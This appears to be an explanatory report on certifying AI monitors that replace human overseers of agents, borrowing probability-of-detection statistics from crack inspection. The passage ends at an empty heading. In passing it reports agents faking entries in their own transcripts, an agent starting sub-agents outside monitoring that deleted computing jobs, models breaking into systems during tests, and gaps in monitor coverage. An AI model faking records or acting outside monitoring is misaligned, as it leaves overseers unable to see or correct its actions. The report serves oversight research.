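# Certifying That an Automated Monitor Can Replace a Human Overseer

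## What does it mean to certify a monitor in place of a human overseer?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting on a computer. It runs commands, edits files, fetches web pages and uses the results to choose its next step, sometimes for hours. Some of those steps do harm, such as deleting files it should have kept, sending private data to an outside server, or following instructions that a stranger planted in a web page. The usual safeguard was human review. A user approved each command, an engineer read the code before it went into the product, or a safety analyst reviewed the records afterwards. Companies now hand much of this checking to a second AI system, called a monitor.

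Certifying a monitor in place of a human overseer means stating, based on tests, that it catches the agent's failures at least as reliably as the person whose checking it replaces. The model for this claim is industrial inspection, where engineers test a new method for finding cracks before relying on it. They run it on parts with cracks of known length and count how many it finds.

### What a monitor does, and whose job it takes

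A monitor is usually a language model that reads an agent's actions, sometimes along with the agent's written reasoning, and then allows each action, blocks it or flags it for someone's attention. Some monitors check an action before it happens. The AI developer Anthropic built one for its test environments after its models had broken into real computer systems during security evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the monitor stops an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

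Other monitors work afterwards, on the full record of what the agent did, called the transcript or trajectory. They cannot prevent the action, but they can detect patterns that no single step reveals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company added monitoring of whole trajectories in 2026, after a long-running model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured.

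A monitor can replace a human overseer, filter cases for them, or advise them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers an example of replacement. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage, and must ask the user before it does anything outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that answers those requests in place of the user.

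The monitors that read transcripts at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly act as filters. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the arrangement, in which monitors read the transcripts and human reviewers examine what is flagged, judge whether it is concerning and decide on a response. With an advising monitor, a person still reviews every case and the monitor only adds an opinion, as when an engineer reads a code change with an AI's comments beside it.

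The consequences of a monitor's mistake depend on its role. If the monitor advises a person, the person can still catch what it missed. If it filters what the person reviews, the person sees only the flagged cases and so never sees a failure the monitor missed, while a false alarm takes only a few minutes to read. If the monitor replaces the person, its verdict generally stands, right or wrong.

A certificate as defined above is for a monitor that replaces a human overseer. Filtering is partly replacement too, because a filter replaces the person on every case it does not pass on. If an analyst used to read all the transcripts and now reads one in a thousand, the filter has taken over the other 999.

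### How little people still look at

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected what OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed about the agents that work inside the two companies. They conclude that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, so a review rate of one in a thousand would be more than ten times the current one.

Neither company published that percentage. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer from a voluntary report that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding trajectories were escalated for review. They had more data for Anthropic, which has stated that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and that people read about 50 a week. Anthropic has not stated the total, but dividing the number of flagged transcripts by the flag rate gives 50 to 100 million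 a week. People therefore read 0.00005% to 0.0001% of transcripts, or one in every one to two million. The calculation combines numbers from separate Anthropic documents and covers only the company's most-used internal platform, so probably only the order of magnitude is reliable.

These counts cover safety review and leave out the users who approve commands and the engineers who read code, but the human share of that work is shrinking too. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of Codex at work inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed permission. The monitor approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to proceed, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The user therefore had 3 decisions to make instead of 720. OpenAI published these figures itself and warned that the ratios depend on the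 setup.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which gives the company a reason to automate it. Anthropic already runs automated review on changes to its infrastructure code.

Speed is one reason to replace human overseers with a monitor, and another is that people get tired of approving every command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users of its coding agent who, after enough prompts, stop paying close attention to what they approve. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had set Codex to run any command beginning with "python" without asking. A monitor may well be better than such inattentive oversight, but showing that it is takes some arithmetic.

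### Two errors and a threshold

A monitor can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm over a harmless case. Its detection probability is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The two rates have different denominators, and neither can be calculated from the other.

A monitor's detection probability and false alarm rate rise and fall together. The monitor typically gives each case a score for how suspicious it looks, and somebody picks a threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. A monitor that flags every case has a detection probability of 100%, even if its scores are useless.

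What the flags are worth in practice depends on a further number, the prevalence, which is the share of all inspected cases that contain a real failure. Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Those look like good numbers. In a million actions there are 100 harmful ones, and the monitor flags 90. The remaining 999,900 are harmless, and 0.5% of them is about 5,000. The monitor therefore raises some 5,090 flags, of which 90 are real. That is 1.8%. In general, with prevalence p, detection probability d and false-alarm rate f:

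share of flags that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

When failures are rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so nearly every flag is a false alarm however good d is.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful actions. Suppose it cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.05% and detection to 70%. The monitor now raises about 570 flags, of which 70 (12%) are real, but it misses 30 harmful actions instead of 10. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a miss does and on who has to deal with the flags. A team that reads 50 a week, as Anthropic's does, would need about two years for the 5,090 flags and eleven weeks for the 570. If the monitor blocks actions and nobody reads the flags, the looser threshold stops about 5,000 legitimate actions.

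A long run of false alarms plausibly also makes reviewers worse at recognizing correct flags. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags about faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Why one accuracy figure cannot do the job

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the monitor gets right, is nearly useless when failures are rare. The table shows the monitor from the example, with 90% detection and 0.5% false alarms, as only the prevalence varies. The last column is for a monitor that never flags anything.

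| Prevalence | Share of flags that are real | Accuracy | Accuracy if the monitor flags nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 99.4% | 94.8% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 64.5% | 99.4% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8% | 99.5% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 99.5% | 99.9999% |

From the third row on, the monitor that does nothing is more accurate. The first row shows how a test set can mislead. A developer who tests on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, a natural choice, will see almost no false alarms among the flags, but will then deploy the monitor in conditions closer to those in row three or four.

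Reporting the detection probability alone removes the prevalence problem, but detection still varies with the kind of failure. Trębacz and colleagues found that the Codex monitor denied 90.3% of cases in which an overeager agent did something risky, such as weakening a security setting or moving data where it should not go, and 99.3% of prompt injections, which are attacks through planted instructions. On the hard version of a benchmark called MonitoringBench, it caught 96.1% of trajectories, but a trajectory counted as caught if the monitor would have rejected any one of its actions, which is easier than rejecting a particular action.

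Even the 99.3% detection rate depends on which attacks are included. It covers attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues report that the monitor let most of the additional missed cases through because it rated them as not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with the rating. The monitor therefore has no single detection rate, since either number can be defended.

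Averaging over kinds of failure can make the monitor look better than the human even when it is worse at catching the failures that matter most. In a hypothetical test with 900 crude failures and 100 subtle ones, the monitor catches 99% of the crude failures and 40% of the subtle ones, while the human catches 90% and 80%. The monitor's overall catch rate is higher, 93% to 89%, but if the subtle failures are the ones that do serious damage, replacing the human would be a mistake.

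### What the certificate has to contain

A certificate therefore has to start by specifying which kinds of failure it covers and which sizes within each kind. For a crack, size is length, and inspectors plot a probability-of-detection (POD) curve that gives the chance of finding a crack at each length. For an agent's failure, size might be the amount of damage or the degree of concealment. The prompt-injection result above shows why the certificate should include size. A monitor that allows trivial deletions but blocks serious ones may be doing what its owner wants.

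The conditions of a certification include the version of the monitor, what it can read, its threshold, and its coverage, meaning the share of agent activity that it sees at all. The published record on coverage is patchy. A security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the rates at which Anthropic's monitors sampled internal traffic. One monitor read every response from the common agent setups in which the model reasons at length. Another read 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. A monitor with a 90% detection probability that reads 0.2% of transcripts will catch about 0.18% of the failures that each show up in a single transcript. The summary also reports that an employee's agent started sub-agents outside the monitoring, and that staff learned of this when one of them deleted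 a large number of computing jobs.

The record a monitor sees may also be false. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that in one incident OpenAI's agents learned to fake the entries for their own commands, so the transcripts no longer matched what the agents had done. A detection probability measured in tests on accurate transcripts does not apply to faked ones. Similarly, Trębacz and colleagues do not offer their monitor as protection against a scheming model, which could word its request innocently or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the monitor does not cover.

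The detection probability needs a confidence bound because it is estimated from a finite number of test cases. A monitor that catches 27 of 30 seeded failures (known failures that testers placed among ordinary cases) and one that catches 270 of 300 both detect 90%. With 95% confidence, the true rate is between about 73% and 98% for the first monitor and between about 86% and 93% for the second, so someone who needs at least 85% can accept only the second.

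The certificate should also include the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, measured on realistic harmless work. This is hard to measure because someone must decide which cases were harmless. Trębacz and colleagues tested their monitor on real requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. If the users were always right, the false-alarm rate is 0.9%. But users get tired and click "approve", so the monitor may have been right not to approve some of the remaining requests. The certificate can leave out prevalence because it depends on where the monitor will be used, and the buyer can put a local estimate into the formula.

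GovAI's list of what companies should report is close to these contents. It includes the share of outputs that companies monitor, the share of realistic synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that the reviewer escalates, and the delay before detection. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting failures across the whole system and counting how many the monitors and people together miss. But both proposals measure a monitor that is still backed up by humans, and neither measures how well a human would have done alone.

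A certificate of replacement depends on comparing the monitor with a human overseer, and that human standard can be almost as lax or as demanding as the certifier chooses. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* compares the monitor with paid testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands while the monitor caught 89%. A monitor could easily outperform a user on the two-hundredth prompt of the day and still do worse than a rested analyst with the full transcript and an hour to read it, so the certificate has to specify the person, the task and the time allowed.

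## How is a probability-of-detection curve built from hits and misses?

Engineers build a probability-of-detection (POD) curve by making test pieces with flaws of known size, having someone inspect them, recording which flaws the inspector found, and fitting a curve to the results.

### From the smallest crack found to the largest crack missed

Knowing the smallest crack an inspection method has ever found is of little help in deciding whether an aircraft is safe, because the method may have missed much larger ones.

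*A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) traces how NASA came to ask how large a crack an inspection could miss. In the Apollo years, engineers checked pressure vessels by proof testing, which means loading a vessel heavily to see whether it fails. The Space Shuttle had to fly repeatedly, so a crack too small to cause failure in a proof test could grow from one flight to the next. Engineers therefore assumed that a part already contained a crack that inspection had missed, and calculated whether it could grow to a dangerous size. To do this, they needed to know how large the missed crack might be. The US Air Force was adopting the same approach in the 1970s.

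Bishop's 1973 study, an early attempt to measure this, used 420 fatigue cracks in 164 aluminum panels, with five to seven inspectors for each inspection method. The statistics were poor. Bishop's formula required cracks of equal size, but the panels had only a few of any one size, so Bishop grouped cracks of different sizes. One group ranged from 0.017 to 0.178 inches deep, and Bishop assigned the whole group's hit rate to its smallest crack, even though the larger cracks had helped raise that rate. A square-root error also more than doubled one of the published flaw sizes. Two of the flaw sizes in NASA's current standard come from this study.

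Berens and Hovey proposed a better method in 1981, a regression that uses cracks of all sizes at once. In the mid-1980s, a group from the Air Force, the engine makers and a research institute drafted a handbook based on POD curves. According to Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms*, the draft was the world's working standard long before the Air Force officially published it in 1999. The current edition is the Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), usually called MIL-HDBK-1823A. The standards body ASTM first approved a matching procedure, E2862, in 2012, and its current edition is *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023).

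An inspector can miss a crack of any size with some small probability, so there is strictly no "largest crack the system can miss", which the handbook aims to determine. Engineers instead choose a detection probability, normally 90%, and look for the crack size at which detection reaches it.

### Running the test

The test flaws have to resemble real ones. In the 1973 study, the makers chemically etched the panels before inspection, which left many cracks visible to a careful eye and made X-ray inspection work much better. Parker and colleagues conclude that some of the resulting flaw sizes may not hold for ordinary, unetched parts. Someone who writes test failures for an AI monitor can likewise make them too obvious.

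The test also needs pieces without cracks, so that an inspector cannot do well by reporting a crack at every site. The Department of Defense recommends at least three times as many clean sites as flawed ones. The 1973 study had no clean panels, so nobody knows how often its inspectors would have reported a crack in sound metal.

Testing three times as many clean sites as flawed ones gives only a rough false-alarm rate. In the handbook's example, 150 clean sites produce no false alarms, but the true rate could still be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence. By the same arithmetic, showing that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 0.5% takes nearly 600 harmless cases with no false alarms.

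The inspection has to be blind, so inspectors may know which way the cracks run but not which pieces have cracks or where. The Department of Defense adds that neither the inspectors nor the inspection system should become familiar with the pieces. For an AI monitor, that means keeping the test cases out of its training data and away from whoever writes its instructions.

Otherwise, the test should resemble ordinary working conditions. Under the handbook, testers should choose several inspectors at random from those who will do the job, rather than test only the best one. They also should not tune the procedure for a high score. Changing the settings after the test requires another demonstration.

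For each flaw, the testers record 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. This discards any score the monitor gave. A signal-response analysis keeps the score and can work with about 40 flaws instead of 60. False alarms go into a separate calculation and do not affect the curve.

### Fitting the curve

In this invented example, testers have written 60 failures for an AI monitor to detect, six at each size from 1 to 10. Size is a rating of how openly the agent misbehaves, from well hidden (1) to blatant (10).

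| Size | Hits out of 6 | POD from the fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 12% |
| 3 | 2 | 27% |
| 4 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 73% |
| 6 | 5 | 88% |
| 7 | 6 | 95% |
| 8 | 6 | 98% |
| 9 | 6 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 6 | 99.8% |

One could simply take the hit rate at each size, but six cases are very few. Even six hits out of six are compatible with a true POD as low as 61%. Larger groups would have to mix sizes, which was Bishop's mistake. The way out is to assume that detection follows a smooth curve and to use all 60 results to find it. The usual curve is

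log(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1·a

where p is the probability of detection, a is the size, and log is the natural logarithm. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of a hit: a POD of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so a straight line would soon run out of bounds. The logarithm of the odds can take any value, and a straight line fits it without trouble. Solving for p gives an S-shaped curve:

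p(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b0 + b1·a))

Of the two unknowns, b1 sets how steeply the curve climbs, and b0 and b1 together set where it lies. Analysts estimate both by maximum likelihood. For any trial pair of values, the formula gives a probability p for each hit in the data and 1 − p for each miss. Multiplying all 60 probabilities gives the likelihood, which is the probability that the test would have turned out exactly as it did. Software adjusts b0 and b1 until the likelihood is as large as possible.

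For the invented data, the best values are about −4.1 and 1.03, and the table uses −4 and 1 to keep the sums easy. With b1 = 1, each step up in size multiplies the odds of a hit by e, or about 2.7. The size with a POD of 50%, a50, is where the log odds are zero:

a50 = −b0 / b1 = 4

At a POD of 90% the log odds are log 9, or 2.197, so

a90 = (2.197 − b0) / b1 = (2.197 + 4) / 1 ≈ 6.2

The analyst can choose among several S-shaped formulas, and the choice affects the result. Some data also fit better when the formula uses the logarithm of size instead of size itself. In one of the handbook's examples, switching to the logarithm raises the final result from 0.197 to 0.211 inches. The Department of Defense warns users not to try several options and pick the one that gives the smallest number.

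### From a90 to a90/95

If the testers wrote another 60 failures of the same sizes, the pattern of hits and misses would differ slightly, and a90 might come out at 5.6 or 6.9. The value from a single test is a best estimate and is too low about half the time, in which case a certificate that relied on it would overstate the monitor's ability to detect failures.

The usual remedy is a90/95, an upper confidence bound on a90. As ASTM explains, the POD at this size is still 90%. The 95% means that if the testers repeated the whole test many times, the calculated bound would lie above the true a90 in 95% of the repeats.

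The bound comes from the same likelihood as the curve. Moving b0 and b1 away from their best values makes the observed hits and misses less probable. A pair of values is plausible if the logarithm of its likelihood falls below the maximum by no more than a cut-off, commonly 1.92, taken from the chi-square distribution. Each plausible pair gives a different S-curve with its own a90, and the largest of these a90 values is a90/95.

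For the invented test, the bound is about 7.8. The best estimate for the monitor was 6.2, so the lack of data raises the figure by more than one and a half points on a ten-point scale. A cautious buyer would credit the monitor with 90% detection only from size 7.8 upwards. More data could lower the bound without any change to the monitor.

### Why about 60 flaws

According to the handbook, a hit/miss test should include at least 60 flaws, and 120 would be significantly better. For a long time, this guidance was based only on experience. Annis and Gandossi (2012) checked it by simulation in *Influence of Sample Size and Other Factors on Hit/Miss Probability of Detection Curves*. They started from a known curve with a true a90 of 0.264, in arbitrary units, and calculated the expected bound for tests of various sizes.

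| Flaws in the test | Expected a90/95 | Distance above the true a90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.350 | 33% |
| 45 | 0.326 | 24% |
| 60 | 0.314 | 19% |
| 90 | 0.302 | 14% |
| 120 | 0.295 | 12% |
| 180 | 0.288 | 9% |

They also checked the bound in 10,000 simulated tests with 61 cracks. It lay above the true a90 about 96% of the time, so it is slightly cautious.

Nothing special happens to the width at 60. The stronger reason for the minimum is that small tests sometimes produce nonsense, such as a curve on which larger flaws are harder to find, or no solution at all. With 31 cracks, the fit broke down in about 0.4% of the simulated tests, even though the sizes were ideally placed. Annis and Gandossi expect it to happen much more often in practice. (Annis was also the main author of the handbook's first edition and wrote its software, so a good deal of the advice in this field goes back to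 one engineer.)

They consider testing 90 flaws often worth the expense, and testing more seldom worth it. That judgment depends on cracks being slow and expensive to make. Test failures for an AI monitor are probably much cheaper to produce, so there is less reason to stop at 90, as long as the extra cases really differ from one another.

The precision of a90 also depends on the flaw sizes tested. These are best spread evenly over the range where POD rises from about 3% to about 97%. On the invented curve, that range is 0.5 to 7.5, so the 18 cases at sizes 8, 9 and 10 add little precision. The testers could not have known this beforehand, because they were trying to find the curve. A small pilot test would help. Without one, Annis and Gandossi advise choosing a range that is too wide rather than too narrow.

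### The simpler test at one size

Sometimes the buyer cares about only one flaw size and does not need the curve. The testers then make many flaws of that size and count the hits. According to AFGROW, a website about crack growth analysis, the Air Force prefers the full curve, while NASA has used the single-size test to qualify its vendors.

Its best-known form is 29 hits out of 29. Suppose that the true POD at this size is only 90%. The chance of 29 hits in a row is then

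0.9^29 = 0.047

For any lower POD, the chance of 29 straight hits is smaller. An inspector whose POD is 90% or less therefore passes less than 5% of the time, and in that sense 29 straight hits show a POD of at least 90% with 95% confidence. With 28 hits, the chance at a POD of 90% would be 0.052, just above the 0.05 limit. In general, the number of straight hits needed to show a POD of P with 95% confidence is log(0.05) / log(P), rounded up.

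If the rule allows one miss, it needs more trials. The chance of at most one miss in n trials, at a POD of 90%, is

0.9^n + n × 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1)

This first falls below 0.05 at n = 46, so the inspector needs at least 45 hits out of 46.

| POD to show, with 95% confidence | Trials if no misses | Trials if one miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Showing a 99% detection rate takes about ten times as many trials as showing 90%, and showing 99.9% would take 2,995 hits without a miss. A claim that a monitor "catches 99%" of some kind of failure therefore needs about 300 separate examples to support it.

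The testers should fix the number of trials beforehand. Parker and colleagues describe a NASA practice in which an inspector who misses one flaw can continue to 46 trials and still pass with 45 hits. An inspector with a true POD of exactly 90% then has a 4.7% chance of passing with 29 straight hits and a 2.5% chance of passing with one miss among the first 29 trials followed by 17 hits. The total chance of passing is 7.2%, so the confidence is about 93% rather than 95%.

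Good inspectors also often fail the test. An inspector with a true POD of 95% gets 29 out of 29 only 23% of the time, and one with a true POD of 99% does so 75% of the time. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a monitor's POD is below 90%.

### What a hit at one size says about larger ones

A pass at size 6 applies only to flaws of that size. ASTM cautions that being able to detect one size with a given probability does not guarantee that the inspection will find a larger flaw. The POD may not rise with size, and even when it does, the larger flaw may still be missed.

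Longer cracks are usually easier to detect because they disturb more metal. It is much less certain that larger AI failures are easier to detect, at least if size means the amount of damage. One routine-looking command that wipes a whole database might attract less suspicion than a clumsy attempt to delete one file.

The fitted curve cannot show such a reversal because its single slope, b1, makes it either rise or fall throughout, so a dip in the middle is averaged out. ASTM suggests checking the curve by sorting the cases into size groups, calculating the observed hit rate in each, and plotting these rates over the curve. With six cases in a group, only a large dip would stand out.

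### Other ways to get a wrong curve

**Detection may level off below 100%.** The formula assumes that POD approaches 1 for large flaws. In some inspections it never does, for instance because the instrument can't reach part of the metal. If detection levels off at 85%, there is no a90, but Annis and Gandossi warn that the software may still print an a90/95.

An AI monitor that reads only part of an agent's activity has such a ceiling, however blatant the failures are. An analyst can add a ceiling to the formula, but only blatant test cases will show that one exists, so some are worth keeping in the test even though they hardly improve the precision of the a90 estimate. In the invented example, the fitted chance of missing a failure of size 10 is about 1 in 400, so a single miss at that size would be a good reason to distrust the curve.

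**The test may consist mostly of easy cases.** The Department of Defense notes a tendency to include too many large flaws, because small ones are hard to make. A mild excess of large flaws does little harm. When Annis and Gandossi shifted all 60 sizes upwards, so that the smallest flaw already had a POD of 50%, a90/95 barely changed. The same shift downwards raised it from 0.314 to 0.392.

A curve cannot be fitted to a test with no misses, which can happen when all the failures are large. If the testers in the invented example had written 30 failures of size 9 and 30 of size 10, there would be a 76% chance of no misses. The developer could then truthfully report 60 hits out of 60, but that result would not show how well the monitor detects failures of size 5. The fit also fails if every missed failure is smaller than every detected one, because the data then put no limit on how steep the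 curve can be.

**The cases may not be independent.** Both the curve and the 29-of-29 rule assume that each case adds new evidence. The Department of Defense gives the example of a barrel of red and green apples. If five inspectors look at the same apple and agree that it is red, they know no more about the share of red apples in the barrel than one inspector would. Likewise, running one transcript through a monitor five times shows how consistent the monitor is but doesn't increase the sample size.

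Near-copies have a similar effect. Suppose the 60 failures are ten rewordings each of six basic ideas, and results for rewordings of the same idea have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides 60 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 11 independent cases.

Pooling unlike groups can be even more misleading. The handbook describes a real analysis that pooled inspections of four different engine disks and gave an a90 of 60 mils (thousandths of an inch) and an a90/95 of 132 mils. The four disks had quite different curves, and the average curve described none of them. An analysis that allowed for the differences gave the same a90 but an a90/95 of 788 mils, about six times as large. The first bound reflected only the uncertainty about the average, but a user needs to know how well inspection will work on the next disk. Testing a monitor on coding, browsing and customer-service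 agents together would create the same problem.

Software will draw the curve beyond the largest and smallest flaw sizes in the test, where its shape comes from the formula alone. In the 1973 study, Bishop had to extrapolate for 9 of the 24 results for individual inspectors, including 6 of the 7 who used X-rays. When Parker and colleagues reworked the X-ray results, three of the flaw sizes that were supposed to have 95% confidence had 50% or less, and two of those were below 20%.

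## What does the monitor's own score add to the measurement?

A hit/miss test discards the monitor's score. With a threshold of 5, a failure that scored 4.9 and one that scored 1 both count as misses, although the monitor nearly caught the first. A signal-response design keeps the score. Engineers write the score, or signal, as â (pronounced "a-hat") and the failure's true size as a, so they call the method "â versus a".

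### From scores to a curve

The testers run the monitor once on each failure of known size, write down the score, and fit a straight line:

â = b0 + b1·a + scatter

Here b1 is the number of points by which the score rises for each unit of size. The scatter is there because failures of the same size do not all get the same score. The analyst assumes that it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation s. The monitor flags a case when its score is above the threshold t, so

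POD(a) = Φ((b0 + b1·a − t) / s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean.

Take an invented monitor with b0 = 1, b1 = 0.8, s = 1.5 and t = 5, and let its score be any number for now. Failures of size 5 score 5 on average, so half of them pass the threshold and the POD is 50%. Failures of size 7 average 6.6, and 86% of them pass. For a POD of 90%, the average score has to be 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold:

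a90 = (t + 1.28·s − b0) / b1 = (5 + 1.92 − 1) / 0.8 ≈ 7.4

Anyone can put a different threshold into the formula without running the monitor again. If harmless cases score 1.5 on average, with the same scatter, the false-alarm rate is the share of their distribution above t.

| Threshold | a50 | a90 | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 5% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 1% |
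| 6 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 0.1% |

The scores also make each case more informative. With 60 cases spread evenly over sizes 1 to 10, the estimate of a90 has a standard error of about 0.36 if the analyst uses the scores and about 0.65 if the analyst reduces them to hits and misses. The upper bound, a90/95, is 8.0 with the scores and about 8.5 with hits and misses. A hit/miss test would need about 190 cases to match the precision of 60 scores. These figures assume that the straight line and the bell curve are right. The handbook's minimums, 40 flaws for a scored test and 60 for a hit/miss test, imply a smaller saving in cases.

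More cases narrow the confidence bound but don't reduce the scatter in the signals. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 40 cracks in bolt holes, where a90, the crack length detected with 90% probability, was 0.033 and a90/95, its 95% upper confidence bound, was 0.042. With 160 cracks, the gap between the two would be roughly half as wide, but a90 would hardly change because cracks of the same length would still give very different signals.

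### Choosing the threshold from harmless cases

In the table, moving the threshold from 5 to 4 improves a90 by more than a point without any change to the monitor. A developer could therefore publish almost any a90 by choosing the threshold. Xia and colleagues say that POD curves are comparable only at equal false-alarm rates, and they decline to rank their own three sensor systems because those rates had not been equalized.

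The threshold should come from the harmless cases. Engineers who inspect metal call the signals from unflawed metal "noise." The Department of Defense wants this noise measured and reported along with the signals from known flaws. It also wants a plot of a90/95 against the threshold. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by the evaluator METR, takes the same approach to AI monitors, setting the threshold at the score that flags 5% of harmless runs.

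The handbook sets a minimum of 100 harmless cases when the false alarm rate must be below 1%, but showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 harmless cases with no false alarms.

Counting the harmless cases that score above the threshold is a safer way to estimate the false-alarm rate than fitting a bell curve to the harmless scores and reading off its tail, as the table does. Counting takes more cases, but I would not trust the fitted curve for an AI monitor because there are few data in the tail. For example, a security engineer who asks an agent to test an exploit is doing legitimate work that may well score 8, and a handful of such sessions could make the real false-alarm rate several times the calculated one.

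### Where AI scores break the assumptions

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for â Versus a Data* (2021) requires a continuous signal, an accurately known size, and a linear relation between the two. The residuals, meaning the differences between the actual scores and the line, must be independent and normally distributed, with the same spread at every size. ASTM considers equal spread more important than a perfectly normal distribution. Scores from 1 to 10 given by a language model mostly don't come close to meeting these requirements, though voltages from an eddy-current probe can.

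Scores on a 1-to-10 scale can't fall outside it, but the invented monitor would have to score a quarter of size-10 failures above 10 and 37% of harmless cases below 1. Real scores pile up at the ends of the scale instead, which bends the line and shrinks the scatter there.

Scores tend to cluster at particular values. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade 2,284 of its own answers to test questions. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the top score 78.9% of the time, which is weak evidence of a bias because many of the answers were presumably good. But on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the most common score was 7.0, at 58.5%, rather than the maximum, which suggests that the model tends to give round numbers. Changing only the scale moved 14.2% of scores by more than 10 points in 100, compared with the 0-to-5 scale. Tasks that called for judgment were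 more sensitive to the scale than those with a checkable answer, and monitoring is mostly judgment. The certificate should therefore state the scale, along with the model version and the prompt.

Rounding scores to whole numbers also makes the threshold ambiguous. If the invented monitor rounds its scores, "flag 5 or more" means a cut at 4.5 on the unrounded score, with an a90 of 6.8 and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, while "flag more than 5" means a cut at 5.5, with an a90 of 8.0 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. An analyst who enters t = 5 gets figures that match neither rule.

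**Some misses don't depend on the size of the failure.** A monitor can overlook a blatant failure and score it 1. If scores scatter normally, this should almost never happen, so the invented monitor should miss only 0.4% of failures at size 10. If it also overlooks 5% of all failures regardless of size, a90 rises from 7.4 to 8.0. The same ceiling spoils a hit/miss curve, but here a plot of the residuals would show it as a separate cluster of very low scores among the large failures.

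### Four repairs

Measuring instruments also saturate, and engineers handle this by treating readings at the ends of the scale as censored observations. An analyst can do the same with a monitor's scores, treating a score of 10 as "10 or more". The likelihood then includes the probability of a score of at least 10, instead of the probability density at exactly 10. Scores at the bottom of the scale, where signal and noise look the same, are treated as "this or less". ASTM requires maximum likelihood for fitting such data. Censoring works when only a minority of the scores are at the ends of the scale. If 79% are at the maximum, most of the data show only that the monitor scored a hit, and most of the advantage over a hit/miss test is lost.

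An ordinal model gives up the idea that scores are quantities and uses only their order. For each score k on the scale,

P(score of k or more) = Φ(b·a − c_k)

with one slope b for all scores and a separate cut-off c_k for each. The step from 3 to 4 may then be much larger than the step from 7 to 8. Each value of k gives the POD curve for the rule "flag k or more", so a ten-point scale gives nine curves from one fit. The cost is nine cut-offs to estimate, and the assumption of a common slope, which the analyst can check by fitting a hit/miss curve at a few thresholds separately. For a monitor that gives whole numbers, this is probably the best default.

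A third possibility is to get a finer score from the model's probabilities. Before a language model writes "yes" or "no", it assigns a probability to each, and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the written verdict as a one-bit degradation of that probability. An analyst can use the probability itself or, better, its log odds, which are unbounded. For numerical scores, *TrustJudge* (2025) and *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) both weight each possible score by the model's probability of giving it. A model that assigns 60% to 3 and 40% to 4 then gives a score of 3.4, and one that assigns 95% to 3 and 5% to 4 gives 3.05, though both would have written "3". This method needs access to the probabilities, which not every provider gives. It may also help less with a monitor that reasons at length first, since nearly all the probability may be on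 one score by the time the monitor writes it.

The last repair is to add explanatory variables, such as the kind of failure, when they affect the score as much as size does. Suppose the invented monitor scores deletions 0.6 points higher than average and security holes 0.6 points lower. Its overall a90 is 7.4, but its a90 is about 6.5 for deletions and 8.0 for security holes. Giving each kind its own b0 in the regression produces a curve for each, and this needs fewer cases than separate tests because the kinds share a slope and a scatter.

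### A data set that could be used this way

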